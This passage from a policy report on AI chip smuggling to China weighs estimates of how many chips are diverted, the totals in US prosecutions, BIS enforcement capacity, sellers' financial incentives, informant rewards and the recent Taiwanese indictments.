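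Sellers can also agree to tests without learning the dates. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the US engineering-biology consortium EBRC, describes a planned programme that suppliers and law enforcement would help design. A chip seller's independent directors could give similar consent without telling the sales and compliance staff. Consent from senior managers alone would be riskier, because prosecutors accuse a Super Micro co-founder of taking part in the diversion at that company.

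Entrapment is a narrower problem. In US law, it is a defence for people the government induced to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. It doesn't arise if the test is used only to measure a failure rate and nobody is charged. If investigators want to prosecute, they should place an ordinary order and accept a refusal. Offering a reluctant reseller three times the market price would weaken the case. It would also spoil the measurement, because the test would no longer show how the reseller treats normal customers.

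Publishing the results can help real smugglers. After GAO's 2007 test, an independent panel found that the investigators had learned every step the NRC would take from its public guidance, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). GAO left sensitive details out of its 2022 public report, and Edison and colleagues waited more than 90 days after warning suppliers before they published.

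A delay protects the public only if someone uses the time to fix the weakness. The NRC still had not required vendors to confirm the smaller licences nearly four years after GAO's report. But keeping the failure rate secret would have removed much of the pressure to act. For AI sellers, testers could publish the number of orders placed and filled, give each seller its own result privately, and share the details of the disguise only with the sellers and BIS.

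## How much goes undetected, and who has reason to look

Nobody has published a test-purchase study of AI chip sellers, so estimates of how many covert purchases those sellers miss rely on indirect evidence, mainly what journalists and officials have found about the black market in China.

### Estimates of the chips reaching China

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They modeled two smuggling routes using factors such as the number of vendors and the chips each one sells in a year, and took the values from press reports.

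Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other listings were similar, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or nearly 100,000 chips. But two brokers can advertise the same stock, and Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake. In October 2023 they had estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate was 11 times that number, largely because journalists had since found much bigger brokers.

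*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI data research group Epoch AI, gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit counts a more powerful chip, such as the B200, as more than one H100. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch combined two calculations to reach it. One multiplies vendors by sales, as CNAS did. The other adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, discounts them for error, and scales the result up to account for undetected cases.

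The scaling depends on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%), based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a simplified example, if 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 25% would imply a total of 520,000, a rate of 10% would imply 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% would imply about 160,000.

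Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of Epoch's list of alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in warehouses but did not say how many servers it saw, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

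The table also includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, as Epoch reports it. All the figures are numbers of chips.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Sales per vendor, which could be anything from 204 to 12,000 chips a year |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1 million | That the CNAS figure for 2024 is a sound base for projecting 2025 |
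| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million | The share of diversions that anyone has detected |

The three estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used CNAS's vendor numbers. If journalists overestimated the brokers' sales, all three estimates are too high.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. At the roughly $35,000 a chip that Earthmade allegedly paid, the difference would buy about 90,000 chips. Chinese importers have little reason to hide such goods from their own customs service, since selling them is legal in China. However, the two countries may classify servers differently, and China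 may record Malaysia as the origin of machines that arrived through another country. The gap is about 240 times the $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS could identify by chip name, which suggests that searching trade records for product names finds very little of the trade.

### What the prosecutions add up to

The amounts below are the Justice Department's own.

| Case | Amount | What it measures |
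|---|---|---|
| Janford | $3.9 million | Payments from China |
| Gatekeeper | $160 million | Exports and attempted exports |
| Earthmade | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled |
| Super Micro, narrow count | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in about three weeks |
| Super Micro, wide count | $2.5 billion | Everything Company-1 bought in two years |

The total is about $970 million with the narrow count and nearly $3 billion with the wide one. Both figures exclude the Thai orders, which never shipped. Press totals differ mostly because some use $510 million for Super Micro and others use $2.5 billion. The department alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China, so the narrow count is probably too low and the wide one somewhat too high.

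At $35,000 a chip, these totals equal about 28,000 and 84,000 chips, or 6% and 18% of Epoch's central figure. Across Epoch's full range, the share could be anywhere from under 3% to about 40%.

None of these percentages is a detection rate. Epoch assumed a detection rate to estimate the total, so any percentage of that total partly reflects the assumption. The prosecutions include goods seized before reaching China, and leave out cases that ended in a refused order or that other countries prosecuted. Prosecutions also come late. Officials arrested Earthmade's owner in October 2026 over orders from 2023 and 2024, so many diversions from 2025 may still come to light.

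For export controls, it also matters whether officials discover a diversion before or after the chips arrive. Resale prices put a rough upper limit on the share of shipments that smugglers lose on the way. In one deal that Epoch AI lists, a broker sold chips worth $180 million at the maker's prices for $230 million. A smuggler who lost more than 22% of the goods would have lost money. In another deal, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, which would cover losses of up to 51%. The markup also has to cover freight and profit, so actual losses were probably much lower, though these are only two deals. The markup should rise if enforcement improves, so it is worth tracking.

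### What BIS has to work with

BIS has 299 enforcement positions and a $122 million enforcement budget for fiscal year 2026, according to Kessler's July testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). It stations 25 enforcement officials abroad, about twice the 12 export control officers it had in June 2025 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The administration has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement in 2027, which would pay for 669 positions, 65 of them overseas. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* puts the whole agency's budget at $235 million in 2026 and the 2027 request at $450 million.

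These officials enforce the controls on all dual-use goods, from machine tools to software, in a country that exports about $2 trillion of goods a year. Most of those goods need no licence, but AI chips alone would be too much for the current staff. Megaspeed's reported imports were worth 38 times BIS's annual enforcement budget. Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and Kessler did not tell Congress how many of the additional officers had gone there.

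Kessler also did not say how many end-use checks BIS makes each year. The power-up test of 30 servers described earlier takes about eight days of work. If all 25 officials abroad did nothing else for 220 days a year, they could carry out fewer than 700 such tests, not counting travel time.

BIS makes so few visits that choosing the right sites is important. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS identifies high-risk shipments to check, records and rates the results, and follows up apparent violations. BIS accepted four of the office's six recommendations. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. More officers would help, but much less if BIS sends them to the wrong sites.

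### A seller's arithmetic

Sellers see far more orders than BIS does, but whether they look closely depends partly on what they stand to lose. Suppose a reseller receives a doubtful order like Earthmade's, for 27 servers costing $7.6 million in total, on which it would earn a 10% margin, or $760,000. Suppose too that the servers have an even chance of going to China. According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, the largest civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the reseller could be fined up to $15.2 million.

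The expected value of shipping, *V*, is:

V = m − q × p × f

Here *m* is the margin, *q* the chance that the order is a diversion, *p* the chance that the seller is fined for a diversion, and *f* the size of the fine. The table gives the result for the maximum fine and for a settlement at a quarter of it. Refusing the order is worth zero. The margin, the odds and the settlement are invented for the example.

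| Chance that a diversion leads to a fine | Maximum fine, $15.2 million | Settlement, $3.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $608,000 | $722,000 |
| 5% | $380,000 | $665,000 |
| 10% | 0 | $570,000 |
| 25% | −$1,140,000 | $285,000 |
| 40% | −$2,280,000 | 0 |
| 50% | −$3,040,000 | −$190,000 |

With the maximum fine, refusing the order is the better choice once the chance of a fine exceeds 10%. With the smaller settlement, the threshold is 40%. The size of the order doesn't change either threshold, because the margin and the fine both grow in proportion to it.

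Suppose the seller could also pay $5,000 for a check that reveals for certain whether the order is a diversion. It would then earn its margin only on legitimate orders, for an expected value of $375,000. If the fine is the maximum, checking is more profitable than shipping without a check once the chance of a fine exceeds about 5%. Real checks are less reliable, but this suggests that inquiries can become worthwhile at a much lower chance of a fine than it would take to make sellers refuse doubtful orders.

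Even 5% may be more than a manufacturer has had reason to expect. The defendants in the five US prosecutions are resellers, buyers, brokers and employees, and none is a manufacturer. The large penalties that Kessler listed for Congress, including $252 million from Applied Materials and $95 million from Cadence, concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and other electronics, not AI chip sales. But a manufacturer also risks bad publicity, investigations and the loss of its right to export, which could cost far more than a fine.

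Sellers can also profit from ignorance. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law encourages companies to do the minimum and otherwise know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. In the example, suppose a seller with no recorded red flag escapes a fine four times out of five when a diversion comes to light. With the maximum fine, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50%, rather than 10%, for refusing the sale to be more profitable. A seller that asks questions may lose this protection because the answers create a record of what it knew.

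Chip designers usually earn much more than 10% on each sale, which would make a doubtful order more tempting. With a 50% margin and the maximum fine, the threshold would be 50% rather than the reseller's 10%. But when chips are scarce, a designer loses very little by refusing a buyer because it can sell the same chips to another at the same price. This supports Nvidia's claim, which Grunewald and Fist quote, that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". The claim is less convincing for a salesperson with a quarterly target, or for a small reseller that cannot easily replace the customer.

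### Nvidia's position and its critics

Bloomberg reports that, as prosecutions accumulated, Jensen Huang moved from denying that anyone had diverted Nvidia's products to playing down the scale of the trade and stressing the duties of companies further down the supply chain. After Taiwan's coast guard seized 56 servers in May 2026, he said Nvidia was "rigorous" in explaining the rules to its partners and called on Super Micro to improve its checks.

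Nvidia's description of the known diversion as "a drop in the ocean" is hard to reconcile with the estimates. Epoch AI calculates that the publicly alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of the computing power China acquired legally or made itself. Most of those allegations are unproven, and Nvidia could fairly object to including Megaspeed, but the figure would still be around 15% without it.

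Nvidia also disagrees with some officials about which buyers deserve suspicion. When asked about sales to companies that allegedly lacked the data-centre space for their orders, it said the United States should welcome young firms' plans to expand in friendly countries and had no reason to fear them, according to Bloomberg. New cloud firms have to order chips before their buildings are ready. But doubtful data-centre capacity is one of BIS's red flags, and Huang has said that Nvidia gives priority to customers who can use its products immediately. Nvidia could support new firms and still address the concern about capacity by taking their orders and holding delivery until their buildings have power.

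### The burden on lawful buyers

Exporters complain that they get more policing without more help. Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* points out that BIS's statement on its 2027 budget request stresses enforcement and does not mention the licensing, outreach and guidance that exporters rely on. The complaint is reasonable because a company that cannot get a quick answer from BIS has to delay the order, refuse it or guess. Some of the additional money would probably prevent more diversions if it paid for staff to answer exporters' questions about particular customers.

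A related argument is that stricter checks will push buyers towards other suppliers. An honest Malaysian cloud firm would usually turn to another reseller of the same Nvidia chips, perhaps one that asks fewer questions. A careful seller can therefore lose business without preventing any covert purchases, which is a good reason to require the same checks of every seller.

Switching to Chinese chips is a bigger step. According to Grunewald and Fist, only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, and the best restricted chips were two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese ones. If Chinese companies with strong reasons to buy domestic chips still preferred American ones, a few weeks of checks would probably not have driven away many foreign customers. The performance gap may have narrowed since then, and long or unpredictable delays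 would do more harm than short ones.

### Paying informants

A scheme that moves hundreds of servers needs drivers, warehouse staff, bookkeepers and technicians, any of whom may notice something that never appears in the paperwork. If 20 people know enough to report a scheme and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In Gatekeeper, one warehouse representative was enough to expose the scheme.

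The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay for such reports. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version offers informants 10% to 30% of any fine above $1 million that the government collects because of their information. People who are not US citizens could also claim, which is essential because most of the witnesses are in Asia. Employees could sue an employer that punished them for reporting. The maximum fine on the 27-server order would earn an informant between $1.5 million and $4.6 million.

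A House committee approved its version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed its own bill unanimously in May, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The Senate bill was still pending in the House in June, according to a law firm's article, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Like the Remote Access Security Act, the proposal will lapse if it does not become law by early January 2027.

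The proposed reward programme for informants is modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Grunewald and Fist say has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Securities cases usually involve companies with money in the United States. A front company in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur may have nothing that US authorities can seize, and if they can't collect a fine, the informant receives nothing. The programme would therefore work best against American resellers and manufacturers. A fixed payment for information that leads to the recovery of chips would help with foreign fronts.

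More reports would also mean more work for BIS, whose officials, Kessler testified, already have more cases and leads than they can handle. Some informants will be mistaken or will want to hurt a competitor. Grunewald and Fist also propose letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. These lawsuits would not have to wait for BIS, but honest sellers would have to defend themselves against weak cases.

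### Stricter liability and more inspectors

Under strict liability, a seller would be liable for a diversion it did not know about. BIS already has some of this power, since it can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew of a violation, though it is reportedly reluctant to do so, according to Grunewald and Fist. They cite a December 2024 Senate subcommittee staff report that urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags properly.

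If BIS used this power more often, sellers would no longer benefit from not asking questions. But it would also punish careful sellers deceived by a convincing front company, and sellers might respond by refusing every new customer in Southeast Asia. BIS could limit both problems by greatly reducing the fine for sellers that had obtained independent evidence, such as confirmation from the data centre's electricity supplier. Sellers would then have a financial reason to collect the evidence that is hardest to fake.

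Raising the fixed limit on fines would have less effect than it seems, because the maximum is already the larger of $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Twice the value is the larger amount for any order above $187,000, which is less than the price of one server. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress that current penalties are too low to deter violators, and the Free Press Journal compares the $374,000 limit with $1.2 million for military exports. Raising the fixed sum to $1.2 million would affect only orders below $600,000, or about two servers. For larger orders, the likelihood of a fine and how close it comes to the maximum matter much more.

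Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that more agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS's enforcement arm cost $87 million and generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures, the Free Press Journal reports. A few large settlements can account for most of such a total, so the next hundred agents may bring in much less than the current average. Revenue is also a poor measure of success, because an inspector who stops a diversion before it happens may produce no fine.

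*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved logistics companies, with digital waybills that are harder to forge. The risk of losing certification would give a distributor more reason to refuse a doubtful order than a fine it does not expect to pay. However, smugglers would have more to gain from recruiting someone inside an approved company, as a group in Taiwan allegedly did.

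### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Governments in transit countries can enter a warehouse or question a witness without needing foreign permission. They have less reason to do so than the United States, because data centres bring them investment and the military risk that concerns the United States falls mostly on other countries. American pressure gives them somewhat more reason to act. In March 2025, after the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister said he had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). The November 2026 rule adds to the pressure by linking licences to a country's cooperation.

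Singapore acted early in at least one large case. Grunewald and Fist report that in January 2025 its authorities arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the destination of $390 million worth of servers sent to Malaysia. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore says it received little American help. It returned Alice Huang's passport in February 2026 because it lacked the evidence to charge her, according to Bloomberg. Transit countries will be less willing to spend effort on American controls if the United States does not answer their requests.

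Taiwan's first known prosecution over smuggled AI chips came on 24 August 2026. Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and two Super Micro employees, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight. The group allegedly sent 74 servers containing B300 chips to China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and tried to send another 56, which the coast guard seized.

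Orders of more than eight such servers require a visit to the customer. The declared buyer ordered 130, according to *輝達高階主管涉案*, a Taiwanese news article by 張. It said it had rented data-centre space for them but could produce only a price quotation, not a lease. The site also lacked the power and racks for the machines. Prosecutors say that the money came from China and that Chang deliberately concealed this. Nvidia says it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that he knew of a diversion. Bloomberg reports that the company also told Taiwanese political officials he should not be under investigation. The officials replied that they had no role in the case. If the prosecutors are right, the check was adequate, but the people applying it ignored the result.

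A second set of indictments, in late September 2026, concerns military-grade chips from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, not AI chips. According to AFP's *Taiwan indicts 10 for alleged resale of US chips to China*, ten people had conspired since 2017 to buy the chips in the name of Taiwan's own defence research institute and relabel them for export. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China* reports that prosecutors say the distributors were deceived. The distributors might have exposed the fraud years earlier by calling the institute on a number the buyers had not supplied.

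Breaking US export rules is not a crime in Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware explains, so prosecutors in both cases had to rely on other offences. In the AI server case, they charged forgery and breach of trust, and are seeking the maximum sentence for Chang, five years in prison. Breach of trust treats the employer as the victim, so the charge would fit poorly if a company's management had knowingly approved the sale. Taiwan now plans to align its export controls with American ones, which could let prosecutors charge companies as well as their employees for the export itself.
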